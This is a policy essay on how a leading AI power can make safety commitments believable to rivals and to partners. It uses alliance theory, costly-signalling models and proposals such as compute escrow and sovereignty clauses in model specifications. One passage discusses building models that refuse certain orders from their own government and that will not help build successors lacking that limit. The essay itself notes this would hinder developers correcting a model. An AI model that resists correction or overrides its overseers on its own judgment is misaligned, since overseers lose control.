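# Reassuring rivals while assuring partners in frontier AI safety commitments

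## What rivals and partners each fear from a leading AI power

In a frontier AI safety commitment, a government or company that leads AI development promises to limit what AI it builds or how it uses AI. For example, a government might pledge to keep humans in control of its weapons, or a company might agree to let outsiders test a model before release. A leader that makes such a promise has two audiences, and wording that reassures one can worry the other. Rivals want to know that the leader will not use its AI against them. Partners, meaning the states and organisations that rely on the leader for protection, computing power or access to its models, want to know that the leader will keep providing these.

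In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced the agreement, said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

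A planner in Beijing has to weigh the promise against Washington's stated aim of staying ahead, and ask whether the promise would hold if the American lead grew much larger. Taipei can reasonably wonder what Washington would trade for an agreement on AI. *CEIAS Considers* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after an earlier meeting with Xi, in May, Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth roughly $14 billion and called it a negotiating chip. Jerdén sees little public evidence, though, that Xi has since come closer to weakening US support for the island.

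### Snyder's two linked choices

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) is the standard account of this bind. It builds on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which no state can be sure of another's intentions, so the steps each takes for its own safety frighten the others and can leave everyone less safe. Snyder argued that a state faces this kind of dilemma with its allies as well as its adversaries, and that the two interact.

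With an ally, a state chooses between support and non-support, and it must balance two fears. Abandonment is the fear that a protector will not help when needed. Entrapment means being drawn by an ally into a conflict over interests one does not share. Strong support eases the ally's fear of abandonment, but it also tends to make the ally more intransigent, which raises the protector's risk of entrapment. Benson (2013) compares such an ally to an insured motorist, who may drive less carefully because the policy covers part of the cost of a crash.

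A state facing an adversary has to choose between firmness and conciliation, and the right choice depends on what the adversary wants, which the state cannot observe. Firmness deters an expansionist, but it feeds a spiral of mutual alarm with an adversary that only wants to keep what it has. Conciliation can end that spiral, but an expansionist may take it for weakness and push harder.

Supporting an ally usually means standing firm against its adversary, and conciliating the adversary usually means giving the ally less. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War, realised that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. By Snyder's account, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. The table restates Snyder's moves in terms of partners and rivals.

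| Leader's move | Effect on the partner | Leader's entrapment risk | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the partner | Fears abandonment less; may become more intransigent | Rises | More alarmed, or deterred if it meant to attack |
| Withhold support | Fears abandonment more; may look elsewhere | Falls | Less alarmed, or emboldened if it meant to attack |
| Stand firm towards the rival | Fears abandonment less | Rises | Deterred if expansionist; alarmed if it only wants security |
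| Conciliate the rival | Fears abandonment more | Falls | Calmer if it only wants security; pushes harder if expansionist |

Snyder notes in a footnote that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over its adversary. This makes a promise hard to draft, because one text cannot easily be both. Nor can a government safely tell each side something different, since diplomatic channels leak. Snyder called the attempt to restrain the ally without alienating it, while deterring the opponent without provoking it, a "straddle". A straddle can produce a better result than either pure strategy, but it can also produce a worse one.

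Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, found this insightful but imprecise, and objected that Snyder splits what is really one choice into two separate games. They built a single game with three players. A Challenger decides whether to make a demand of a Protégé, and if it does, the Protégé concedes or holds firm. If the Protégé holds firm, a Defender decides whether to support it. If the Defender does, the Challenger must back down or fight. If the Defender doesn't, the Protégé gives in, and then either stays with the Defender or leaves. They assume the Defender would rather see its Protégé lose the dispute than go to war, but would rather go to war than lose the Protégé altogether.

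Under those assumptions, an unequivocal commitment works only when the Protégé's threat to leave is highly credible. Otherwise the Defender does best by keeping its support uncertain. This sometimes both deters the Challenger and restrains the Protégé, but it always fails against a Challenger that prefers fighting to backing down. The result depends on the assumed preferences, and the model was made to explain 1914, but its logic is still uncomfortable for AI partners. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, though middle powers can preserve some real choice if they act together. A partner with no good alternative supplier has a weak threat to leave, so a calculating leader would offer it vague promises.

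Snyder thought the alliance dilemma was milder in a world with two great powers than in one with several, and he noted that the superpowers could conciliate each other with less worry about their allies. This makes the leader's position easier, but it doesn't help an ally that stays in the alliance because it has no alternative.

### Four tasks that look alike

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by threatening to harm it if it does. Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on a partner by threatening to respond on the partner's behalf. This threat is harder to make believable, because most states will obviously fight for their own territory, but their willingness to fight for a partner is less certain. Zagare and Kilgour give the example of Cold War doubts that the United States would sacrifice New York or Washington to defend Paris or Bonn.

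Reassurance means convincing a rival that the leader will not attack or coerce it if it holds back, while assurance means convincing a partner that the leader will protect and supply it. Much of the literature uses "reassurance" for both, which obscures the fact that a leader can succeed at one and fail at the other. If a leading state verifiably gives up its AI tools for offensive cyber operations, its rival has one less reason to fear it. But its partner gains no chips or defensive software, and if the leader had threatened to use those tools in response to an attack on the partner, extended deterrence is weaker. If the leader instead ships the partner a large stock of advanced chips, this assures the partner, but the rival may see it as arming an enemy.

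Deterrence and reassurance address the same rival and depend on each other. A threat to retaliate gives a rival reason to hold back only if it expects that holding back will spare it from retaliation. *The Myth of the Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, an essay in the Security and Strategy Journal, argues that Western states cannot credibly deter and reassure Russia at the same time, and that they should choose deterrence. Its premise is that nobody can reliably tell a defensive alliance from an offensive one.

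That conclusion depends largely on the essay's judgement that Russia is bent on expansion whatever the West does. Firmness would also be the recommended response to such a rival under Snyder's framework. The dilemma exists because governments are usually unsure which kind of rival they face. If US officials became certain that China would exploit any restraint, the two-audience problem would largely disappear, because they would only need to deter China and assure partners, without also trying to reassure China.

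### What protection means when the threat is AI

During the Cold War, a partner wanted troops and a nuclear power willing to fight for it. A partner in 2026 may want those too, but depending on a leader's AI adds three needs. The first is access to the best models for its own defence, above all to find and fix software vulnerabilities before an attacker uses them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decides which NATO allies may use the most cyber-capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The second is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The third is help if someone attacks it with AI, whether technical aid or a threat of retaliation.

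A protector can therefore abandon a partner without a war, because switching off a model leaves the partner exposed even if the protector keeps every treaty promise. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, European officials and commentators speak of a "kill switch", and a brief shutoff of leading US models in 2026, after a June order from Washington, increased Europe's desire for its own AI systems.

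AI also changes how entrapment could happen. A partner equipped with the leader's strongest cyber models might provoke a neighbour it would otherwise have left alone, and the neighbour might blame the leader. Fear of this gives the leader a motive, and some would say a justification, for holding back. In a 2026 article that draws on Snyder, Rubin argues that a state may break its duty to defend an ally if it reasonably believes the ally is very likely to entrap it soon, and if voicing its concerns cannot lower that likelihood. This implies that a partner could lose the leader's protection through its own conduct.

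### Who counts as a rival and who as a partner

The main rival of the United States is China, and its partners on AI include countries that are not treaty allies. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government and a group of other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes as a pledge to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, reports that the signatories include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were to sign the following week. India and the Gulf states have no mutual-defence treaty with Washington. They are partners on AI because they want chips and models, and their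 fear of abandonment is mostly a fear of losing supply. They also risk entrapment, since the declaration commits them to guard sensitive AI technology from hostile actors in a contest chiefly between Washington and Beijing.

A company's rivals are the other developers racing it to build and sell the strongest models, and its partners are the customers, agencies and governments that depend on its models. A company can also become a foreign state's rival without choosing to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The analysts repeatedly treated the abilities of DeepMind, a British-based laboratory owned by Google, as an extension of American state power. A foreign defence ministry may therefore read a company's promises to its competitors, and a government's promise of restraint will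 be unconvincing if the companies on its territory are free to ignore it.

### The fear of a decisive lead

A rival's gravest fear is that the race could end with the leader holding a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on other states and keep that position. Patell and Guest call the worst use of this advantage "trampling", which means undermining another country's survival.

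A state that expects to be at another's mercy in five years, but isn't today, has a reason to fight now. Attacking to stop another state from becoming stronger later is called preventive war. The leader may sincerely promise to behave well, but its rival would have to rely on that promise after losing the means to enforce it. Signalling theory addresses how a leader might make such a promise believable. By Patell and Guest's account, the rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to trample anyone.

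Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival's planners put even odds on each of those, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of being trampled is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Suppose also that a war now would reliably stop the leader and would do the rival a tenth as much harm as being trampled. On a crude comparison of expected losses, war looks worthwhile. If the planners lower their estimate for American intentions from one in two to one in five, the chance of being trampled falls to 5 per cent and war no longer looks worthwhile. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint can be useful without being certain, because a modest gain in the rival's confidence may keep it below the threshold for attack.

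Analysts disagree about whether such an advantage could exist. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers on the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks. He argues that such AI would give no state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, nor a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test either in realistic conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements, systems cut off from outside networks and other ways of delivering a warhead. These obstacles do not depend on AI staying weak, so rapid progress since 2025 does not by itself refute the argument. However, the argument covers only states with a survivable nuclear arsenal, so it offers little reassurance to a rival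 without one.

Even if Fearon is right, the danger could remain. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, distinguishes strategic reality from leaders' beliefs about it, and warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt preventive action even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Miles Brundage gives a similar warning about a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. Researchers disagree about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and co-authors at the high end of estimates and Burdette and co-authors at the low end. For someone drafting a commitment, a rival's beliefs about a disarming strike matter more than its technical feasibility, and those beliefs are easier to influence than to measure.

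A decisive lead in AI should worry the leader's partners too, though they rarely come up in this debate. Snyder observed that the United States depended on its European allies only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. A leader with no rival left to contain would lose that reason to protect its partners.

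## Making a promise of restraint believable to a rival

A leader close to a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it is sincere, because the promise may stop a rival from attacking while an attack could still work. The rival knows this, so the promise alone is little evidence of sincerity. Patell and Guest ask what could make such a promise credible. They define restraint narrowly, as a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI made that easy. Giving up the pursuit of superintelligence or keeping American and Chinese capabilities in balance might also prevent a war, but they leave those options aside.

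Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve the United States itself, since a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. This is their answer to the objection, which some Americans will raise, that Washington owes its rivals no reassurance. They add that Washington at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

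A leader can make its promise more believable by revealing what it wants, or by changing what it will later be able or willing to do. Revealing intentions helps less than usual with AI, because what a leader wants today may be a poor guide to what it will want once it dominates everyone else.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats to defend distant commitments believable. It could tie its own hands, making it difficult or impossible to back out. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this with a second method, sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty for breaking their word, which Fearon called an audience cost. For example, voters who heard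 the promise might punish them. Leaders sink costs by spending something at once, such as by mobilising troops, which shows how much they care.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) distinguishes these methods by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of cost. The examples in the table come from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University that applied the scheme to AI.

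| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the leader pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing to account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the leader recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

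Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, a government that builds a nuclear base abroad takes on a sunk cost for construction and an installment cost for upkeep. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost when a state threatens war, because the state pays for them now but they would reduce its losses if war came. Patell and Guest apply the same idea to promises of restraint, where a leader would instead recover its cost by not exploiting its advantage. Compute escrow would work this way, with another party holding the leader's chips and able to seize them if the leader breaks its word.

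Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory and has attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 means extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. All four kinds made the threat more credible at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did so at a cost of 2. This is mildly encouraging for escrow, but the participants judged a threat between two unnamed countries, which is very different from Chinese officials judging an American promise not to attack.

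### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that promises of good behaviour are systematically harder to believe than threats. A state that is growing stronger will be more willing to fight later than it is now, which makes its threats more credible. Its promises become less credible, because a hostile state would also behave well while others could still stop it. In Yoder's example, American observers in the early 2000s could not tell whether China cooperated because it accepted the existing order or because it was biding its time. If the United States led in AI, Beijing would have the same difficulty judging whether American restraint would last.

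The rival needs evidence about how the leader will behave when it is far stronger, and the leader's conduct today may not provide it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Penalties that deter the leader today may also stop working. A fine that would hurt the United States now could be trivial once AI has multiplied its economy, and the country would have more to gain from cheating.

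The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and the same people may want different things once they are able to dominate others. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would give, so anyone's past behavior is weak evidence of how they would use it, and a rival may assume that the power will corrupt them.

Both problems weaken a public promise, the most familiar way of tying hands. Voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Foreign governments can punish a state for breaking its promise only if it still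 needs something from them, and a state with a decisive advantage may not.

Allies could in principle enforce a protector's promise to a rival by leaving if the protector proves untrustworthy. Yoder points out that this works only if the allies matter to the protector and can credibly leave. Partners that depend on American chips and models because they have no alternative can do little to enforce an American promise to China. A leader that makes its partners more dependent therefore loses a way to reassure its rival.

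Restraint can have drawbacks even for honest leaders. A United States that meant China no harm might still want to keep the cyber weapons it uses to deter Russia, and its reluctance to give them up would look much like bad faith to Beijing.

### A model of the leader and its rival

Patell and Guest set out the logic in a small four-step game, which they adapted from Fearon's work and from Robert Powell's work on wars caused by shifting power.

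1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which it is. The rival does not, and puts a probability π on its being restrained.
2. The leader promises restraint and attaches a cost m to the promise.
3. The rival sees m and decides whether to attack at once. A war costs each side c and ends the game.
4. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival V_B, which is more than c. If the leader refrains, apart from any cost it has attached to its promise, both sides end at zero.

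Suppose that V_D is 10, though this number and those that follow are only illustrative. The table shows what an aggressive leader ends up with at the last step if it has tied its hands, so that it loses m only if it cheats, and if it has sunk the cost, so that it loses m whether or not it cheats.

| Kind of cost | m | If it exploits its advantage | If it refrains | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
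| Tying hands | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 | Exploits |
| Tying hands | 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Refrains |
| Sunk | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | −6 | Exploits |
| Sunk | 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | −12 | Exploits |

Tying hands restrains an aggressive leader only if m is at least V_D. When it does, both types of leader make the promise, because the rival would attack a leader that refused, and both keep it. The promise therefore works even though the rival learns nothing from it about the leader's character.

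A sunk cost doesn't change the leader's final choice, because exploiting the advantage is still worth 10 more than refraining. It could still make the promise believable if only a restrained leader were willing to pay it, but an aggressive leader would pay more. If a war would cost each side 3, a restrained leader would pay up to 3 to avoid it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 13, because peace would spare it the war and also let it collect its prize of 10. A payment of 3 or less therefore wouldn't distinguish the two, and a payment of 5 would be a sign of aggression, because only an aggressive leader would find it worthwhile.

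Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them whatever it does. Reducible costs work like tied hands, because a leader that gets back 12 only if it refrains from cheating has no reason to cheat for a gain of 10. The advantage of reducible costs is that the penalty doesn't depend on voters or allies choosing to punish the leader, since the leader has already handed over what it would forfeit.

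Patell and Guest find one case in which a promise with tied hands reveals the leader's type. An aggressive leader might fear that a rival will overtake it if it doesn't use its advantage. If that prospect is at least as bad for the leader as a war, and the penalty for cheating is at least V_D + c, or 13 here, it would rather fight at once than bind itself. Only a restrained leader would then make the promise. This is not much comfort, because when a leader refuses to promise, the rival learns that it is aggressive and attacks.

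### How sure the rival needs to be

Now suppose that no penalty is large enough, so that an aggressive leader would exploit its advantage. Both types still promise restraint, and the rival is left with its original belief π. If it holds back, it loses V_B with probability 1 − π. If it attacks, it loses c for certain. It therefore does better to hold back when

(1 − π) × V_B ≤ c, which is the same as π ≥ 1 − c/V_B.

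If c = 3 and V_B = 20, the threshold for π is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. When π is 0.8, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 4, which is more than c, so it attacks. When π is 0.9, the expected loss is 2, which is less than c, so it holds back.

The type-shift problem makes the threshold harder to reach. A rival might be 95 per cent sure that today's leader is restrained, but see a 15 per cent chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive before it has to choose. Its confidence then falls to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is below the threshold. Patell and Guest say such a change also threatens a promise backed by tied hands, but under their payoffs it does so only if the penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the promise. A penalty of 12 restrains a leader that would gain 10, whenever it became aggressive.

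The threshold depends heavily on how much the rival would lose from an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China or the United States would lightly attack another nuclear power, or that an attack would reliably destroy the other's AI programme. If the rival's loss from a war is 15 instead of 3, the threshold drops to 0.25. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington accepted a danger of nuclear war, and think a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Then V_B would be larger, and the threshold would rise again.

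The game also assumes that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. A real rival would be less sure. If it saw a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the United States is on course to get one, the combined chance would be 25 per cent. Its expected loss from holding back would then be 0.25 × (1 − π) × 20, and the threshold for π would fall from 0.85 to 0.4. If the combined chance were below 15 per cent, the rival would have no reason to attack even a leader it knew to be aggressive.

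Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives a reason to think that chance is low: he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute dominance. Rendall and colleagues are less confident of this, and think the work AI agents already do in building AI may be the early stages of a self-reinforcing acceleration. A rival that expects to catch up eventually also needs less from a promise, because the promise has to last only as long as the leader's advantage.

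Partial reassurance can therefore suffice if the rival is unsure about both the leader's prospects and its intentions. It may fail in the case planners worry about most, when the leader is certain to dominate and domination would be ruinous for the rival. If V_D rises from 10 to 30, a penalty of 12 is no longer enough to restrain the leader, which may have nothing worth 30 that it could put at risk. A rival that considers domination a hundred times worse than war would have to be 99 per cent sure of the leader's restraint. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja go further in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

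Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks that trust can be built deliberately. But they concede that damage to a leader's reputation would probably not be enough to make it keep its promise. The objection seems right about that extreme case, but it doesn't show that governments face it now.

### Taking the option away

If no penalty is large enough to deter cheating, a leader might make cheating impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could build AI that lacks the capabilities needed to overpower another country, such as the ability to design radically new weapons or mount devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build AI that has these capabilities but refuses to use them, even on its own government's orders. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would not have to fear the leader's intentions, even if they changed.

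Nobody can yet make a promise to restrain a model's dangerous capabilities believable to a rival. These capabilities tend to emerge as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately, but they cannot reliably make a model refuse every request of a given kind. Even a model that refused to design weapons could make discoveries in physics or biology that people then turned into weapons, and preventing this would mean giving up a good deal of useful research. The rival would also need to verify that no secret, unrestricted model existed.

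Another difficulty is that AI increasingly helps build its successors. A guarantee on one model is worth little if that model helps build another without it, so each generation would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could conflict with safety. Developers want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a guarantee that no one can remove would limit that ability. The same technique could also make bad principles as hard to remove as good ones.

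A guarantee of restraint can be useful even if it doesn't cover everything. For example, active shields, weapons built so that they can fire only in response to an attack, would rule out one way of striking first.

### Measures available now

Patell and Guest also propose steps that need no technical breakthrough. They expect each step to be too weak alone but hope that several together might be enough. In the model, some would raise the rival's belief π, and others would slightly increase the penalty m.

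**Diplomacy.** A private assurance requires no sacrifice, so it proves little. The Shenzhen pledge on military AI will prove little more until the two governments explain how it would work. Regular talks still help somewhat with the type-shift problem, because each new administration has to renew the promise in person. They also give the leader a chance to find out whether the rival believes the promise, which may otherwise not become clear until too late. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally commit not to launch pre-emptive attacks on each other's AI progress, as a baseline for further measures.

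The content of diplomatic promises also matters. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urge Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise its authority. They worry that China's leaders could see American AI as an existential threat if the United States used it for political influence abroad, for instance to stir up dissent in China. A promise that covered only military attack would not address that fear. They also suggest that the United States fix flaws in widely used open-source software to show that its lead can benefit everyone. In Patell and Guest's model, this would be a sunk cost that an aggressive leader would gladly accept, but it would still remove weaknesses that attackers could use against China and against America's partners.

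**Sovereignty in model specifications.** Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models, the documents that set out how a developer's AI should behave and that the developer uses in training. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Adding the pledge to model specifications would signal restraint without guaranteeing it, because training does not reliably make models follow their specifications and officials might get round the specifications.

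The government could strengthen the signal with rules that limit who may use a version without the principle, require an audit of each removal, and allow changes to the text only through a public process. An official who wanted to misuse the model would then have to break several rules and involve more people, any of whom might object. But private companies write most of these specifications, so Washington would need their cooperation or a law.

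A president could appoint people with a record of caring about sovereignty and using force sparingly, particularly to posts that oversee secret weapons. Rivals may not notice such appointments unless the government draws attention to them. The next president can also replace these officials, so the type-shift problem applies in full.

The weapons that would most worry a rival would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for protecting its most sensitive technology. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, so only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees learn about them. Patell and Guest suggest barring such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest including the under secretary of defense for policy, who helps to oversee these programmes, in talks with rivals. They admit that announcing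 special rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm a rival, which might conclude that such weapons were coming.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking it. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits such operations to 60 days, and that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest propose requiring the president at least to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. This would give opponents of a first strike (which they define as an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons) a chance to object.

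Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers in combat and end within hours. Also, if the president gives the congressional intelligence committees no advance notice of a covert operation, current law requires only that he inform them "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline. Even a well-drafted law would restrain a president only if Congress was inclined to object, and Congress may be no more protective of China than voters are.

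Promises to partners can also create a loophole in a promise of restraint. The United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme partly as the defence of another nation. Patell and Guest note that a future government could likewise excuse trampling a rival as the defence of an ally. A rival judging an American promise of restraint will therefore want to know what the United States has promised its partners, and how freely it could invoke those promises to justify an attack.

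## What makes a partner believe it will be protected

A state that promises to defend a partner is promising to accept harm it could avoid by staying out. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

Luebkemeier (2025) sets three conditions for a commitment to protect a partner: the rival has to believe it, the protector has to find it tolerable, and the partner has to feel safe under it. NATO's history suggests that satisfying both the protector and the partner can be harder than convincing the rival. Treaty wording often reflects this difficulty. NATO's Article 5, quoted in *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026), treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but obliges each member to take only "such action as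 it deems necessary".

### Giving up the option to stay out

Schelling's remedy was for the protector to give up options that others would expect it to find too attractive in an emergency, as an army gives up retreat by burning the bridge behind it. He argued that confidence within an alliance depends on this. When deterrence fails, he thought, it is usually because someone saw an option that the protector had forgotten to rule out.

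Stationing troops on the partner's territory is the standard way to do this. Schelling's example was the small Western garrison in Berlin. It could not have stopped a Soviet assault, but if its soldiers had died, Washington would have found it very hard to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Britain now has tripwire forces in Northern and Eastern Europe, but Clark (2025) warns in *Extended deterrence* that Britain's "barebones" nuclear arsenal leaves it unprepared to respond to provocation by nuclear-armed adversaries.

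A partner can also make it hard for its protector to stay out of a conflict. Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off mainland China, where evacuation under fire would have been very difficult. If the Chinese Communists attacked, the troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them. Schelling called this a shrewd move for Chiang, but it also increased Washington's risk of entrapment.

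A public statement can help a little. In 1962 President Kennedy declared that if a nuclear missile was launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere, the United States would respond with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought this threat probably contradicted Kennedy's policy of proportionate response, but that announcing it must have made full retaliation somewhat more likely. A lukewarm statement does much less. In February 2025 Trump said he supported Article 5 but didn't think there would be any reason for it. Freedman comments that Europeans can take no real comfort from such statements, because they give little idea of what Trump would do in an emergency.

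The 2026 US National Defense Strategy keeps the nuclear promise to NATO but calls on European allies to provide most of the conventional deterrence. RUSI's *NATO 3.0* reports that American officials have repeatedly drawn this distinction to persuade Europeans that the nuclear guarantee has not changed. The distinction is problematic by Schelling's logic, because American soldiers in the path of an attack helped make the nuclear threat believable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) adds that Washington damaged its credibility by threatening to annex Greenland, a territory of NATO member Denmark.

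A partner that relies on the leader's AI can apply Schelling's test to supply as well as defence, by asking which ways of cutting off its access the leader has given up.

### Why assuring a partner takes more than deterring a rival

Sukin quotes Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, as saying that 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed 95 per cent. A simple comparison of losses can reproduce both numbers, though Healey was not reporting a measurement.

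Suppose that a piece of territory is worth 1 to an attacker and that retaliation would cost it 20. If p is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worth 1 − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds 1/20, or 5 per cent. In general, the attacker holds back when

p > gain / punishment.

Now suppose that the partner can either build its own defence programme at a cost of k, or rely on its protector and lose L if the protector abandons it. If q is its confidence in the protector, relying on it carries an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. The partner does better to forgo its own programme when

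(1 − q) × L ≤ k, which is the same as q ≥ 1 − k/L.

If k is 1 and L is 20, q must be at least 0.95. The formula has the same form as the rival's threshold for trusting a promise of restraint, because the partner would also risk a large loss to avoid a smaller one.

This version assumes that the partner's own programme would work and that an attack is otherwise certain. If the partner instead puts the chance of an attack at a, the threshold becomes 1 − k/(aL). The table shows how much this changes the threshold.

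| Partner's situation | k | L | a | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healey's Europeans | 1 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Attack looks unlikely | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Own programme is very expensive | 10 | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| Own programme is cheap | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 99% |

Most partners of a leading AI power are probably closer to the third row than the first, because competitive models and data centres would be very expensive for them to build. They may therefore stay with a leader they only half trust. If AI became cheaper to build, they would need to trust the leader more before giving up their own programmes, even if its behaviour had not changed.

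The partner in Healey's remark needs more than the 5 per cent chance of retaliation that deters the attacker, because the partner cannot see the attacker's calculations. If the partner knew that 5 per cent was enough, it would expect no attack and should be content with 5 per cent as well. But if the territory is worth 10 to the attacker instead of 1, deterrence takes a 50 per cent chance of retaliation, and the partner has to plan for that possibility.

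In *Healey is Wrong*, Santoro and Glosserman (2016) argued that this doubt about the attacker had become the main problem. America's allies trusted it to respond, but were not convinced that North Korea, China and Russia understood its resolve. One Japanese participant in a discussion was confident that Washington would retaliate for a North Korean attack, but pointed out that retaliation would not help someone who was already dead. Even a q of 100 per cent is little comfort if the response punishes the attacker without preventing the damage. A partner worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks would likewise have reason to value defensive software more than a promise of retaliation.

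Their view that allies trust Washington now looks outdated. Hoell (2026) describes a "crisis of extended deterrence" in which allies doubt that the United States would still take severe nuclear risks for them and, increasingly, that it has the political will to do so.

The historian Michael Howard argued in a 1983 essay on deterrence and reassurance that more weapons may not restore a partner's confidence. He defined reassurance as persuading a country's own people, and those of its allies, that the benefits of military action or preparation would outweigh the costs. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet missiles. Howard wrote that this might be appropriate for deterrence, but that the prospect of even a limited nuclear war in Europe terrified the public there.

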